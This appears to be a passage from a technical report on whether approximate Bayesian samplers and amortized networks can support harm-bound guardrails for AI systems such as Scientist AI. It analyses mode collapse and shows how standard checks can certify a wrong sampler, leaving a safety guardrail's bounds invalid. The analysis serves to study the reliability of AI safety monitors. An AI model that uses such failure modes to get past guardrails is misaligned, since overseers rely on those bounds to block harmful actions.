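Suppose the exact posterior P has two separate modes, A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. A GFlowNet with distribution Q has found only A, and samples the theories within A in the right proportions. Each theory in A is then 1/0.6 times as probable under Q as under P.

If Ẑ, the GFlowNet's estimate of the total reward Z, settles at 0.6 × Z, it cancels the factor of 1/0.6 and makes the trajectory balance loss zero on every trajectory the sampler draws. Training on those trajectories pushes Ẑ towards this value. Comparing Ẑ with Z would reveal the discrepancy, but nobody can compute Z.

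KL(Q||P) is log(1/0.6) ≈ 0.51 nats, the total variation is 0.4, and KL(P||Q) is infinite. A real network usually gives B some tiny probability instead of zero. If that probability is one in a billion, KL(P||Q) is 7.6 nats. The loss on a trajectory to B is about 413, but this adds only 0.0000004 to the average loss.

A sampler that trains on its own draws also tends to stay in the mode it finds first. *Proximal Diffusion Neural Sampler* (2025) shows this with a related kind of neural sampler on a standard model of magnetism, a 24 × 24 grid of spins at low temperature. The model has two opposite ordered patterns, which are equally probable by symmetry. The sampler quickly collapsed into one of these modes, and training on its own samples then reinforced that mode.

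If the true theory is in B, more data makes the error worse. Suppose each new observation favours the true theory over those in A by 0.1 nats on average. After 100 more observations, A's exact posterior probability is typically about 0.007%, and KL(Q||P) has risen to 9.6 nats. After 1,000, it is nearly 100 nats. The error grows in proportion to n, fast enough to destroy consistency. A GFlowNet that retrains on its own samples can still keep its loss at zero by adjusting Ẑ to the total reward in A. It then converges to the best theory in A, with the same loss as if it had found the true one.

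### How much trained samplers miss

To measure what a sampler misses, we need a target that we can compute by other means. Tristan Deleu and colleagues tested their GFlowNet on causal diagrams of five variables. They computed the exact posterior by enumerating all 29,281 diagrams, then compared the exact probabilities of features, such as a particular arrow, with the GFlowNet's estimates. The estimates closely matched the exact values. But a sampler can visit every diagram in so small a space during training, so we can infer little from this result about ten variables, which have 4 × 10^18 possible diagrams.

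Lazar Atanackovic and Emmanuel Bengio (2024), in *Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks*, studied how GFlowNets behave on states they did not visit in training. They used all 72,296 graphs of up to seven nodes in two colours and held out 10% of them. They computed the exact flows and action probabilities of a perfect GFlowNet, then trained ordinary networks to imitate these on the other 90%. The networks generalised well to the held-out graphs. Some matched the target distribution better than a GFlowNet trained in the usual way with access to every graph.

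This is encouraging about what networks can learn, but it doesn't show that a GFlowNet would find a mode it had never visited. The correct flow through a partial graph includes the rewards of every graph that can grow from it, including the held-out ones. Atanackovic and Bengio acknowledge this leak and allowed it deliberately, to test whether the functions are learnable at all. When the researchers shuffled the rewards among the graphs, the networks took longer to learn the correct policy. So the networks were exploiting regularities in the rewards, which would not help them find a true theory that looks unlike every good theory found so far.

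*Beyond ELBOs* (Blessing, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compared 12 sampling methods on targets with known modes. The main comparison has no GFlowNet results, but it includes several diffusion samplers, which are closely related to GFlowNets and turn random noise into a sample through many small learned steps. On a mixture of 40 bell curves in two dimensions, every method except mean-field inference reached all 40. In 50 and 200 dimensions, only the diffusion samplers avoided collapsing onto some of the modes.

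The ELBO gave no warning of this. In 50 dimensions, mean-field inference had an ELBO of −3.69, where a perfect sampler would score zero. This equals −log 40, the score for reproducing one of 40 equal modes perfectly and omitting the other 39. The diffusion samplers scored between −13 and −185. The same reversal appears on a target built from a neural network trained on images of clothing, where Blessing and colleagues scored coverage from 0 (all samples in one of ten classes) to 1 (equal numbers in every class):

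| Method | Coverage | ELBO |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | 0.22 | −18 |
| Mean-field | 0.00 | −58 |
| General bridge sampler (diffusion) | 0.62 | −2,199 |
| Denoising diffusion sampler | 0.62 | −2,618 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | 0.00 | −12,188 |

Part of the difference arises because the ELBO of a diffusion sampler also counts errors in its intermediate steps. Blessing and colleagues recommend the evidence upper bound, or EUBO, which equals log Z + KL(P||Q), so it rises sharply when a sampler omits a mode. The intermediate steps loosen this bound too. On the 40 bell curves in 50 dimensions, mean-field inference missed 39 modes but still scored better on the EUBO too, with 164 against 292 for the denoising diffusion sampler (lower is better). Computing the EUBO requires samples from the exact posterior, which are available only for test problems.

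### Training on theories the sampler would not draw

Training on more varied trajectories may help a sampler find the theories it misses. But Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Adaptive Teachers for Amortized Samplers* that taking random actions and replaying good theories mostly lead to modes close to those the sampler already finds.

They instead train a second GFlowNet, the teacher, to propose objects on which the main sampler has a high loss. The teacher's reward for an object is the main sampler's loss on it, multiplied by a power of the object's own reward. The loss gets 20 times the weight if the main sampler draws the object too rarely. Unlike a store of past examples, the teacher can propose objects that neither network has seen before.

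One test used a four-dimensional grid with 32 positions along each side, or about a million cells. Cells with high rewards lie behind walls of low reward, and a decoy region offers moderate rewards. We can calculate from the reward formula that 1,296 cells have the highest reward.

| Source of training trajectories | High-reward cells found |
|---|---|
| The sampler alone | 17 |
| With random actions added | 24 |
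| With replay of high-loss objects | 47 |
| With replay of high-reward objects | 120 |
| With the teacher | 247 |

The teacher found about 15 times as many modes as the sampler alone, but this was still less than a fifth of the total. The measured distance between the sampled distribution and the target hardly changed, at 1.634 × 10^(−6) with the teacher and 1.635 × 10^(−6) without. After a mode is discovered, the sampler must still learn to draw it with the right frequency.

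The results were better on two continuous targets with known Z. Kim and colleagues estimated Z by averaging the importance weight (the reward divided by the sampler's probability) over the sampler's draws. In our two-mode example, this average would be 0.6 × Z, so the shortfall indicates how much of the target the sampler covers. For a mixture of 25 bell curves, the estimate of log Z was 1.01 too low when the sampler trained on its own draws, which corresponds to covering about 37% of the target, or roughly nine of the 25 modes if they are equally probable. When the sampler trained with the teacher, the estimate was only 0.005 too low. On a 32-dimensional target, the teacher raised coverage by this measure from about 7% to 98%.

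Kim and colleagues prove that joint training has a stationary point at which the main sampler is exact, but they do not prove that training reaches it. The teacher learns from losses on objects already sampled, so its estimate of where undiscovered modes lie is also a guess. Both networks may keep missing a region that resembles nothing in the teacher's training.

Varied training data can also do harm. Atanackovic and Bengio mixed the sampler's own trajectories with trajectories that end in each graph equally often. On their two harder tasks, raising the share of the second kind improved the network's implicit estimates of the rewards but worsened the distribution it sampled from. With some other choices of training data, the sampled distribution did not converge. A network of limited size may have to lose accuracy where most of the probability lies to gain it elsewhere.

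da Silva, Souza and colleagues instead divide the space. They train separate GFlowNets on different parts of it in parallel, and then a further GFlowNet learns how much probability each part should receive. In their experiments this improved mode coverage over training a single GFlowNet. In our example, it would work well if A and B fell into different parts, because a sampler confined to the part containing B cannot settle in A. It could still miss a mode within its own part.

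### Checks that can pass a wrong sampler

Common ways of evaluating GFlowNets can favor the less accurate sampler. da Silva, Alves and colleagues examined a score called accuracy, which is the average reward of the samples divided by the average reward under the target, capped at 100%. They proved that GFlowNets trained without forcing the flow into each finished object to equal its reward may sample incorrectly even at zero loss. Two such variants still scored 100% on every task tested. A GFlowNet with standard trajectory balance, whose samples matched the target far better, scored 94% on one task and 81% on another. Counting the good objects found during training also favored the less accurate variants.

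Their alternative, flow consistency in subgraphs, draws a small batch of objects and compares their relative probabilities under the sampler with their relative rewards, neither of which requires Z. The score is the total variation between the two, averaged over many batches. On two test problems, its rank correlation with the true total variation was 0.99 and 0.90, and it took up to a thousand times less computation. If every batch has a positive chance of selection, the score is zero only for an exact sampler.

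In the two-mode example, a batch containing theories from both A and B would expose the error, but a batch entirely from A would score zero. The check therefore depends on how the batches are drawn, and in practice da Silva, Alves and colleagues draw them from a fixed policy that may almost never reach B. They also give a statistical bound on the total variation, but it includes an unknown error multiplied by a large factor, the number of objects divided by twice the batch size. For diagrams of ten variables and batches of 100, that factor is about 2 × 10^16.

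Statisticians often use the Pareto-k diagnostic, developed by Aki Vehtari and colleagues, to decide whether importance weights are reliable. It fits a curve to the largest weights to estimate k, which measures how heavy their tail is. A common rule is to distrust the results if k exceeds about 0.7. In our example, every theory that the sampler draws has the same weight, 0.6 × Z, so the weights have no tail and the sampler passes. The effective sample size, another common measure, falls as the weights vary more, so here it would be 100% of the draws.

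Stein discrepancies compare the samples with the slope of the log posterior, which does not depend on Z. But the slope near one mode contains almost no information about a distant one. Suppose A and B are bell curves with standard deviation 1, centred ten units apart. Moving from A towards B, the slope stays almost the same as A's alone until close to the midpoint, five standard deviations from A's centre. Fewer than one in three million samples from A would fall beyond the midpoint.

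Simulation-based calibration, which Sean Talts and colleagues introduced in 2018, tests the inference method on simulated data. The modeller draws a theory from the prior, simulates data from it, and runs the sampler on the data. The modeller then ranks the true theory's value of some quantity among the values from the sampler's draws. If inference is exact, every rank is equally likely over many repetitions. This check can expose a missing mode, because the true theory will sometimes lie in that mode.

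However, calibration averages over all the datasets that the prior predicts, so the sampler may pass the test but fail on the real one. Suppose it misses 40% of the posterior on one dataset in a hundred. With 1,000 simulations and 99 draws in each, we expect each of the 100 possible ranks to occur ten times. The true theory would be in a missing mode in about four simulations. Even if all four gave the same rank, its expected count would rise only from 10 to 14, and chance typically moves a count by about three. A sampler that ignored the data and returned the prior would also pass. For a GFlowNet that has to be trained separately on each dataset, the test would take 1,000 training runs.

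The most direct check is to search for the missing modes. *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (2026) argues that detection is easier than sampling because it needs only one point in each missing region and an estimate of the local curvature, which indicates how much probability the region holds. On test problems with known answers, the method estimated the missing probability to within 0.001, using 2.7% as much compute as training. A reference method based on sequential Monte Carlo was less accurate and used 70% to 280% as much compute as training. On some samplers built for the test, the reference method estimated zero missing probability even though up to 64% of the probability was in the wrong place.

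The paper states that its check cannot certify a sampler. With R searches, a mode that a single search finds with probability below 1/R will probably be missing from both the estimate and the warning signs. At that threshold, 1,000 searches still have about a 37% chance of missing the mode. The tests also used smooth targets, where a search can follow the slope uphill. Programs and causal diagrams have no curvature to measure, so the method would need a different way to estimate how much probability surrounds a newly found theory.

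### Correcting the samples

Importance weighting can correct a sampler without retraining it. The modeller rescales the draws' importance weights to add up to one, then multiplies each draw's contribution to an average by its weight. If the sampler gives every theory some positive probability, these averages converge to the exact posterior averages as the number of draws grows.

Sourav Chatterjee and Persi Diaconis showed that the number of draws needed is roughly e^(KL(P||Q)), provided that log(P/Q) is usually close to its average. This is about 150 draws for a divergence of 5 nats and nearly 500 million for 20 nats. A missing mode violates this condition, and the formula can then give far too low a number. If Q gives B a probability of one in a million, KL(P||Q) is 4.9 nats and the formula gives about 130 draws. But log(P/Q) is −0.5 in A and 12.9 in B, never close to its average, and the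 sampler takes about a million draws to reach B once. Until it reaches B, all the weights are equal, so reweighting has no effect.

Kim and colleagues' results also show that importance weighting is most effective on samplers that already reach every mode. It reduced the error in log Z from 0.137 to 0.005 for the sampler trained with a teacher, but only from 1.11 to 1.01 for the sampler that covered about nine of 25 modes.

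Adaptive importance sampling uses the weights from each round of draws to choose where to draw next. Carter, Elvira and Whitammer (2026), in *Amortised Adaptive Importance Sampling*, train a small network to make this choice. On targets from the family used in training, their method outperformed both samplers trained for a single target and untrained adaptive methods. A world model's posterior changes with every observation, so the method would suit it only if the training family resembled the later posteriors. Past draws also give no direct information about regions they haven't reached.

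Markov chain steps are the other standard correction. If the chain makes small changes to the sampler's draws, it quickly corrects errors in the shape of A, but it still has to cross the low-probability region between A and B. If it uses the sampler to propose complete theories, it takes about as long to find B as importance weighting does.

The table compares these options for a missing mode to which the sampler gives probability ε:

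| Repair | Exact in the compute limit? | Typical cost of reaching the missing mode |
|---|---|---|
| More training on the sampler's own draws | No guarantee | 1/ε draws, and more if training lowers ε further |
| Training with exploration | Only if the network can represent the posterior and training finds the optimum | 1 / (probability that an exploratory trajectory reaches the mode) |
| Importance weighting | Yes, if ε > 0 for every region of the posterior | 1/ε draws |
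| Metropolis–Hastings with the sampler's proposals | Yes, on the same condition | 1/ε proposals |
| Small Markov chain steps from the sampler's draws | Yes, if such steps connect all the theories | Exponential in the depth of the valley |

More data does not lower 1/ε. If the missing mode contains the true theory, extra observations make that mode more important to find but do not make the sampler any more likely to draw from it. But after the sampler draws the theory once, the modeller can add it to the training set, so the GFlowNet trains on it directly and does not have to find it again by chance.

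### Starting from theories that people already have

Bengio proposes to address missing modes by giving the system every theory in human science. The sampler would not have to discover these theories, because anyone can compute the prior and likelihood of a theory already written down. He adds that a sensible prior will favour them, since the system can describe a known theory briefly by citing where it appears. A reference to one of 100 million documents takes about 27 bits.

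This would help a lot in the two-mode example. If someone already knows one of the theories in B, the modeller can use the backward policy to take it apart, producing a trajectory, and compute the loss on that trajectory. When the sampler gives B a probability of one in a billion, a single evaluation gives a loss of about 413, whereas the sampler would need about a billion draws to find B.

The proposal is hard to carry out because a theory has to cover all the observations, while a scientific paper usually explains only a small part of the world. A person or a network has to fill in the rest. If they do it badly, the completed theory will fit the data poorly, and the system may discard a correct idea. The system would therefore need to test more than one version of each theory.

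Bengio claims only an approximate guarantee, under which the modes still missing would be theories that humans have missed too. A guardrail based on Bengio and colleagues' proposal could at least account for dangers that existing science predicts. It would protect much less against an AI system that is better at science than people are, because the harm might follow from a theory nobody has written down.

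## Networks trained to output Bayesian predictions directly

A GFlowNet learns the posterior from a reward that scores each finished theory. A network can also learn the posterior from simulated examples. The modeller draws a theory from the prior, simulates a dataset from it, and trains the network to infer the theory from the data. After many examples, the network can output a posterior for the real data in a single run. The modeller must be able to simulate data from each theory, but never has to calculate a likelihood.

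### Why the best guess is the posterior

Suppose two theories about a coin are equally likely under the prior. Under the first, the coin lands heads 90% of the time, and under the second, 50%. Among simulated examples with a single toss that lands heads, 0.9/1.4, or about 64%, come from the first theory. A network that receives only this toss does best by giving the first theory that probability, which is its exact posterior probability.

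In general, the loss on each example is −log q(theory | data), where q is the network's output and the theory is the one that generated the data. Over all simulated examples,

average loss = average of −log P(theory | data) + average of KL(exact posterior||q)

The first term does not depend on the network. The second, the excess loss, is zero only if the network outputs the exact posterior for essentially every dataset that the prior can produce. The minimum of the total loss is the first term, which is usually unknown, so the modeller can't determine the excess loss from the training curve. A GFlowNet's loss, by contrast, falls to zero when sampling is exact.

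Neural posterior estimation uses this method to output a distribution over a theory's parameters. Prior-data fitted networks (PFNs), which Samuel Müller and colleagues introduced in 2022, predict the next observation instead. *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Nagler, 2023) proves that the log loss for this prediction is lowest at the exact posterior predictive, which is the average of the theories' forecasts weighted by their posterior probabilities. A PFN gives this average without representing any theory explicitly.

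The best-known PFN is TabPFN, a transformer that takes a whole table of labelled examples as input and predicts the label of a new row. Its prior is a distribution over randomly generated causal models, and *TabClustPFN* (2026) reports that TabPFN was trained on about 130 million simulated datasets. Noah Hollmann and colleagues published a more general version in *Nature* in 2025, and *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (2026) cites two later ones, TabPFN-2.5 and TabPFN-3.

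*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) explains that a PFN recovers the exact posterior predictive in the limit of infinitely many simulated tasks, if the network is large enough and the optimisation succeeds. This guarantee concerns the limit of training compute and doesn't establish whether the network's predictions converge to the truth as real data accumulate.

### An error averaged over the prior

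The excess loss uses KL(exact posterior||q), the opposite direction from the ELBO that trains the encoders in latent-state models. This direction penalises missing modes heavily, so a mode that the network missed on every dataset would show up clearly in the training loss.

However, a constant error in this direction can prevent consistency. Once the exact posterior has almost all its mass on the true theory, a network with an error of K nats can give that theory a probability of only about e^(−K). For 1 nat this is 37%, so 63% of the probability can remain on false theories however large n becomes. The error therefore has to go to zero, whereas with variational inference an error that stayed at 10 nats was harmless in the limit of infinite data.

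Training limits only the average error over datasets from the prior, and the real data come from one theory. By Bayes' rule, a dataset is P(truth | data)/P(truth) times as likely under the true theory as under the prior as a whole. Therefore

average error under the truth = average over simulated datasets of [P(truth | data) / P(truth)] × error

The true theory's posterior probability can't exceed one, so the network's average error under that theory is at most the excess loss divided by the theory's prior probability. If the excess loss is 0.001 nats and the prior probability is 0.001, the average error can be as large as 1 nat.

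With very little data, the posterior probability of the truth is close to its prior probability, so the factor in square brackets is about 1 and the network is about as accurate under the truth as on average. On datasets that identify the truth, the factor approaches 1,000. The guarantee is therefore weakest where the exact posterior has concentrated on the truth, as it eventually does according to the consistency theorems.

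Small errors of this kind can hide a serious risk. If the exact probability of some outcome is 1% and the network assigns it one in a million, the KL error is only 0.08 nats. An excess loss of 0.001 nats would permit this even if the true theory had a prior probability of 1%.

For complex theories, the bound is useless. For it to be informative about a theory with a 300-bit description and a prior probability of 2^(−300), the network's excess loss would have to be far below 10^(−90) nats. Such a theory would also almost certainly never appear in training. Even a theory with a prior probability of one in a billion has only about a 12% chance of appearing among 130 million simulated datasets.

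A network can do well on a theory it has never trained on if it has trained on similar ones. When theories have continuous parameters, the network has to generalise this way, because each exact setting has prior probability zero. How well this works depends on the network and on how smoothly the posterior changes with the data.

### How many simulations are enough

Frazier, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *The Statistical Accuracy of Neural Posterior and Likelihood Estimation*, study how the number of simulated datasets N has to grow with the number of real observations n. In their setting, the modeller first reduces each dataset to a few summary statistics, so the target is the posterior given those summaries. If γ_N² limits the expected KL error at the value that the real summaries approach, the network's posterior contracts at a rate of about

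ε_n + γ_N

where ε_n is slightly slower than the usual 1/√n. The simulations have to make γ_N at least as small as ε_n, or the network's error will dominate.

For a smooth posterior, the number of simulations required is of order

n^((2β + d)/(2β)) × a power of log n

where d is the number of parameters plus the number of summaries and β is the smoothness of the posterior. With five parameters, ten summaries, β = 10 and 1,000 observations, Frazier and colleagues give a figure of about 178,000 simulations. This omits the factor of log n in their own formula, which raises it to about 1.2 million. With β = 2, the power of n alone is about 2 × 10^14. At β = 10, ten times as much real data requires about 56 times as many simulations, each of them ten times as long.

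These figures assume that the network learns as fast as the best possible method for functions of that smoothness. Frazier and colleagues know of no proof that the usual networks do. However, about n log n simulations are enough if the network's family of distributions includes the exact posterior.

They also prove that if the exact posterior becomes normal with the right width, the network's posterior does too, provided γ_N shrinks faster than 1/√n. That would preserve accurate uncertainty, which mean-field inference loses. But both results assume that the posterior changes by at most a fixed constant, independent of n, times the change in the summaries, and this looks too strong. In a smooth model, the posterior's width is about 1/√n, so shifting the summaries by that amount changes the posterior substantially, and the constant has to grow like √n. This leaves a gap in the proofs, although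 the experiments support the main conclusion that N must grow faster than n.

In one experiment, the model describes microscopic impurities in steel and has three unknown parameters. The table gives the coverage of intervals for the rate of impurities over 100 repeated runs with 1,000 observations:

| Simulations | Coverage of 80% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| n = 1,000 | 97% | 100% |
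| n log n ≈ 6,900 | 87% | 99% |
| n^(3/2) ≈ 32,000 | 84% | 98% |
| n² = 1,000,000 | 80% | 95% |

Too few simulations made these intervals too wide. In a second model with four parameters, they could also be too narrow. With 100 observations and about 460 simulations, nominal 80% intervals contained the true value in only 35% of runs.

More simulations do not help when the real data look unlike anything the prior produces. Frazier and colleagues tested this with a time-series model in which the variance is always at least 1. Increasing the number of simulations, N, reduced the KL error when the observed variance was 0.99, but not when it was 0.01, because almost none of the simulations resembled the data. A world model will probably have this problem, since no prior over theories covers every way the real world can behave.

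### Datasets longer than those in training

The training loss also averages over dataset sizes. The first TabPFN trained on sizes drawn uniformly from 1 to 1,023, so each size has about a thousandth of the weight, and an average excess loss of 0.001 nats is compatible with an excess of about 1 nat at any single size. Sizes above 1,023 don't affect the loss at all, so two networks with identical training losses can give completely different answers for 2,000 observations.

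Consistency describes a predictor's behavior as the number of observations n goes to infinity, so minimizing the loss on datasets of limited size can't guarantee it. Nagler sees no reason to expect a PFN to behave like a Bayesian predictor, under any prior, at dataset sizes it wasn't trained on. Yet TabPFN's predictions kept improving with more than 1,000 observations.

To explain this, Nagler splits the prediction error into variance, which comes from the randomness of the dataset, and bias, which remains after averaging over datasets. The variance shrinks if no single observation has much influence. In a transformer, the attention weights sum to one across the n observations, so each observation's weight is of order 1/n. Nagler proves for a one-layer transformer that the random part of the prediction shrinks like 1/√n. This holds for any fixed parameters, trained or not, so the improvement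 is not evidence of Bayesian inference.

The bias is harder to remove. Suppose the probability of a "yes" label at input x is x², the inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, and a predictor averages the labels of all observations within 0.5 of the query. At x = 0, its prediction converges to 8.3%, the average of x² over the window, although the true probability is zero. Pre-training could tune the window to the best width for datasets of up to 1,000 observations, but removing the bias requires the window to keep shrinking as the dataset grows.

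Nagler proves that any predictor whose bias vanishes for a rich enough class of truths must be local, meaning that in the limit only observations close to the query affect its prediction. Attention gives more weight to observations similar to the query, but distant ones keep some influence. A fixed transformer's bias may become small, but there is no general reason for it to reach zero.

A simulation with five input features supported this. Across 500 datasets, TabPFN's variance fell in proportion to 1/n throughout, but its squared bias stopped falling at around 1,000 observations, close to the largest size in training. Nagler then gave the network only the observations nearest to each query, about 60 of them for a dataset of 10,000. The bias continued to fall, though the variance was slightly higher. This correction relies on similar inputs having similar labels, which is reasonable for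 many tables but less so for a world model, where a distant observation may be the one that rules out a theory.

Training on longer datasets raises the limit. *Survival In-Context* (2026) describes later PFNs that accept much more data, including TabICL, which Jingang Qu and colleagues designed for large tables. In a standard transformer, computation grows with the square of the number of observations, so training on datasets ten times as long takes about 100 times as much computation per dataset. An agent that keeps collecting experience will eventually exceed any fixed limit.

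### Overconfidence on the training distribution

The concern so far has been theories and datasets that training rarely covers, but Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) found in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* that networks can be overconfident even on average over the prior. They counted how often the network's credible regions contained the parameters that had generated the simulated data, a test closely related to simulation-based calibration.

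Their seven benchmarks had at most three parameters to infer and ranged from a toy problem to gravitational waves from colliding black holes. They used between 1,024 and 131,072 simulations and tested neural posterior estimation, several other neural methods, and older methods that keep only simulations close to the observed data. Every method gave overconfident regions on at least one benchmark. Overconfidence tended to be worse with few simulations, but using many did not guarantee good coverage.

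Averaging the posteriors of five separately trained networks gave higher coverage than a single network did on average, although some of the averaged posteriors were still overconfident. A modeller can also adjust the stated level, for example by reporting a network's nominal 98% regions as 95% regions if they contain the truth 95% of the time. Both remedies are practical for amortized methods because a trained network can be tested on new simulations without retraining. Evaluating methods that repeat the inference for each dataset took about 2,800 CPU days per method, compared with 200 for amortized ones.

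However, as with simulation-based calibration, correct coverage on average over the prior does not guarantee correct coverage under the true theory. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026), which builds on this work, argues that avoiding overconfidence is a more realistic goal than a perfect posterior. That goal suits a scientist who wants to avoid excluding the true value, but very wide posteriors can meet it and would not satisfy a consistency theorem.

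Other remedies tailor training to the observed dataset. Frazier and colleagues recommend preconditioning, which adds training simulations that resemble the observed data, and *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (2026) develops it for simulators that do not match reality. Preconditioning makes relevant examples more common in training, but the modeller has to run new simulations for each dataset and so loses much of the benefit of amortization.

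*Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency* (2025) trains the network by penalising variation across theories in the ratio prior × likelihood / posterior. By Bayes' rule, this ratio equals P(data) for an exact posterior, so it is the same for every theory. The penalty can therefore be applied to real data without knowing the true theory, but it needs a likelihood that the modeller can compute or estimate. If it compares only theories that the network draws, it cannot detect modes that the network misses, a limitation it shares with the GFlowNet.

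### Are language models' predictions Bayesian?

A language model can also learn from examples in its input without any change to its weights (in-context learning). Several papers propose that this is approximate Bayesian inference, with a prior the model acquired from its training text. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested one consequence of this idea.

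A Bayesian who has a uniform prior over a coin's bias and has seen 15 heads in 50 tosses predicts heads on the next toss with probability 16/52, or 30.8%. If the Bayesian then simulates 100 more tosses by sampling from these predictions, updating after each one, the predicted probability will rise in some runs and fall in others. On average it must stay at 30.8%, because simulated tosses contain no new information about the coin. This is the martingale property, and any Bayesian predictor has it when the order of the observations does not matter.

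As in Doob's theorem, the predictions then converge along each invented sequence, and the distribution of the limits acts as a posterior over theories. *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors* (2025) builds on this idea to get uncertainty estimates from PFNs, which otherwise give only a prediction.

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, on some tasks, GPT-4. They gave each model a series of observations, let it generate more, and checked whether the statistics stayed within the range expected of a reference Bayesian model.

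- With 50 coin tosses and 25 generated ones, most models passed, though GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. With 100 generated tosses, failures were more frequent.
- With 100 draws from a normal distribution, every model in the main comparison except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 deviated from the reference model in other settings.
- In a task written in ordinary language, about patients with or without a symptom and a disease, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both deviated.

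They also measured how quickly uncertainty about the coin's bias shrank with more observations. It should halve with four times the data. It shrank more slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had few observations. The larger GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to the correct rate.

Failures on long sequences are weaker evidence than failures on short ones. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step will do so at least once in 63% of 100-step sequences, even if its individual predictions are good. Falck and colleagues anticipated this, so they removed outliers and concentrated on short sequences. They suggest that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on the coins than the larger GPT-3. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results don't establish how current ones behave.

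Passing the test would not prove consistency either. A model that always predicts 50% has the martingale property and never learns anything. The test can show that a predictor is not Bayesian, but not whether its implied prior includes the truth.

### Scientist AI's inference machine

Bengio and colleagues plan to use both forms of amortization in Scientist AI. One network samples theories, and a second, the inference machine, trains on synthetic data from those theories to answer questions directly. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery (2023)* describes a forerunner, a network that predicts experimental results by amortizing the average over sampled causal diagrams.

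Bengio and colleagues argue that a description of how the world works is usually much simpler than the computation needed to answer questions about it. For example, the rules of Go fit on a page, but playing well takes a large network. On this view, real data are needed only to identify the theories that describe how the world works.

Training on theories sampled from the posterior instead of the prior greatly reduces the averaging problem. The error under the true theory is at most the average excess loss divided by the fraction of training draws that select that theory. If the sampler draws the true theory half the time, the error is at most twice the average, compared with 1,000 times when sampling from a prior that gives the true theory a probability of 0.001. This factor approaches 1 as the posterior concentrates on the true theory.

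But the improvement depends on the sampler. If the sampler misses the true theory, the inference machine never trains on that theory's predictions, yet its loss can still reach the minimum. In the earlier two-mode example, where the sampler omits 40% of the posterior, a perfectly trained inference machine reproduces the predictions of the remaining 60%, so its probability for an event can be wrong by up to 0.4. More computation for the inference machine would only bring it closer to these incorrect predictions.

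The error is also an average over questions. If one type of question makes up a millionth of the training set, an average excess loss of 0.001 nats allows an error of 1,000 nats on that type, which is too loose a limit to be useful. Bengio and colleagues note that synthetic data can include dangerous situations that are rare in real data, so the designers can ask about them more often. This works for dangers that the designers can describe or that the sampled theories generate.

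*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, similarly expects a network to converge to the true posterior if it is larger or trained for longer. It cites TabPFN as a sign that approximate Bayesian inference over theories can become tractable. TabPFN shows that one network can make good predictions on many small problems. But it was trained on tables of limited size drawn from a prior designed for the purpose, whereas a world model has to keep learning from a growing record, and the true theory of that record may be extremely improbable under the prior.

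## What happens to a harm bound when the posterior is approximate

A harm bound is an upper limit on the probability that an action causes harm. A guardrail can compute this limit for each proposed action and reject any action whose limit is too high. Bengio and colleagues derive such bounds from the exact posterior. The bounds remain valid despite large errors in the posterior when the data are i.i.d., but a tiny error can invalidate them when the data are dependent.

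### The bounds for an exact posterior

Harm is a yes-or-no event, and each theory gives it a probability for a proposed action. The probability under the true theory is the one that matters, but nobody knows which theory is true. Averaging over the posterior can hide a serious warning. Suppose three theories remain:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
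| A | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0018 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.0060 |

The average probability of harm is 0.87%, so a guardrail that compares this average with a 1% threshold would allow the action. If C is true, the action causes harm 60% of the time.

For i.i.d. data, Proposition 3.3 uses the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and harm probability, which here is C. After enough observations, harm is at least as probable under this theory as under the true one, for every action at once. This follows because the chosen theory's product is, by definition, at least as large as the true theory's. True theory dominance guarantees that the true theory eventually has the highest posterior probability. The chosen theory's product can then be as large only if its harm probability is at least as high as the true theory's.

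With dependent data, the truth may never dominate the posterior. Proposition 4.2 guarantees only that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the truth's posterior probability never falls below δ times its prior probability. The proof uses the reciprocal of the truth's posterior probability. If the truth generates the data, the expected next value of this reciprocal is never above its present value, so by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. Bengio and colleagues compare it to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If the price had more than a 10% chance of rising tenfold, an investor could buy the stock, wait for the rise and make money on average.

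Two harm bounds follow, each valid with probability at least 1 − δ. Proposition 4.3 divides the largest product by δ times the truth's prior probability. If that prior is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, the table gives a bound of 0.006/(0.05 × 0.01) = 12, which is useless because no probability exceeds one.

Proposition 4.5 is much stronger. It uses a ranking of the theories from most to least probable. A theory is a candidate if its probability is at least α times the total probability of itself and all theories ranked above it. If α is below δ times the truth's prior probability, the truth is a candidate at every time step (Proposition 4.4), so the highest harm probability among the candidates is a valid bound. With α just under 0.0005, all three theories in the table are candidates and the bound is 60%. With α = 0.05, theory C is no longer a candidate and the bound falls to 2%.

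The number of candidates is always finite, but it can be large. If the most probable theory has a posterior probability of one half and α is 0.0005, there can be nearly 1,400 candidates.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a bandit with ten actions. Each action has a known list of ten binary features, and its average reward is the number of those features that also appear in a hidden string of ten binary digits. Rewards have a variance of 1 around this average. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible strings as equally likely, updates its beliefs after every reward, and favours actions with a high expected reward. The high rewards it seeks can also cause harm, because the bandit explodes and the episode ends if a reward exceeds a certain threshold. Otherwise the episode lasts up to 25 steps.

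The experiment used 10,000 episodes for each of four guardrails. Each guardrail rejects an action when its estimate of the action's harm probability exceeds a limit C.

- One guardrail knew the true string. It nearly eliminated deaths when C was small, but at C = 0.1 they were frequent. If every action had a 10% risk, 93% of full episodes would end in an explosion.
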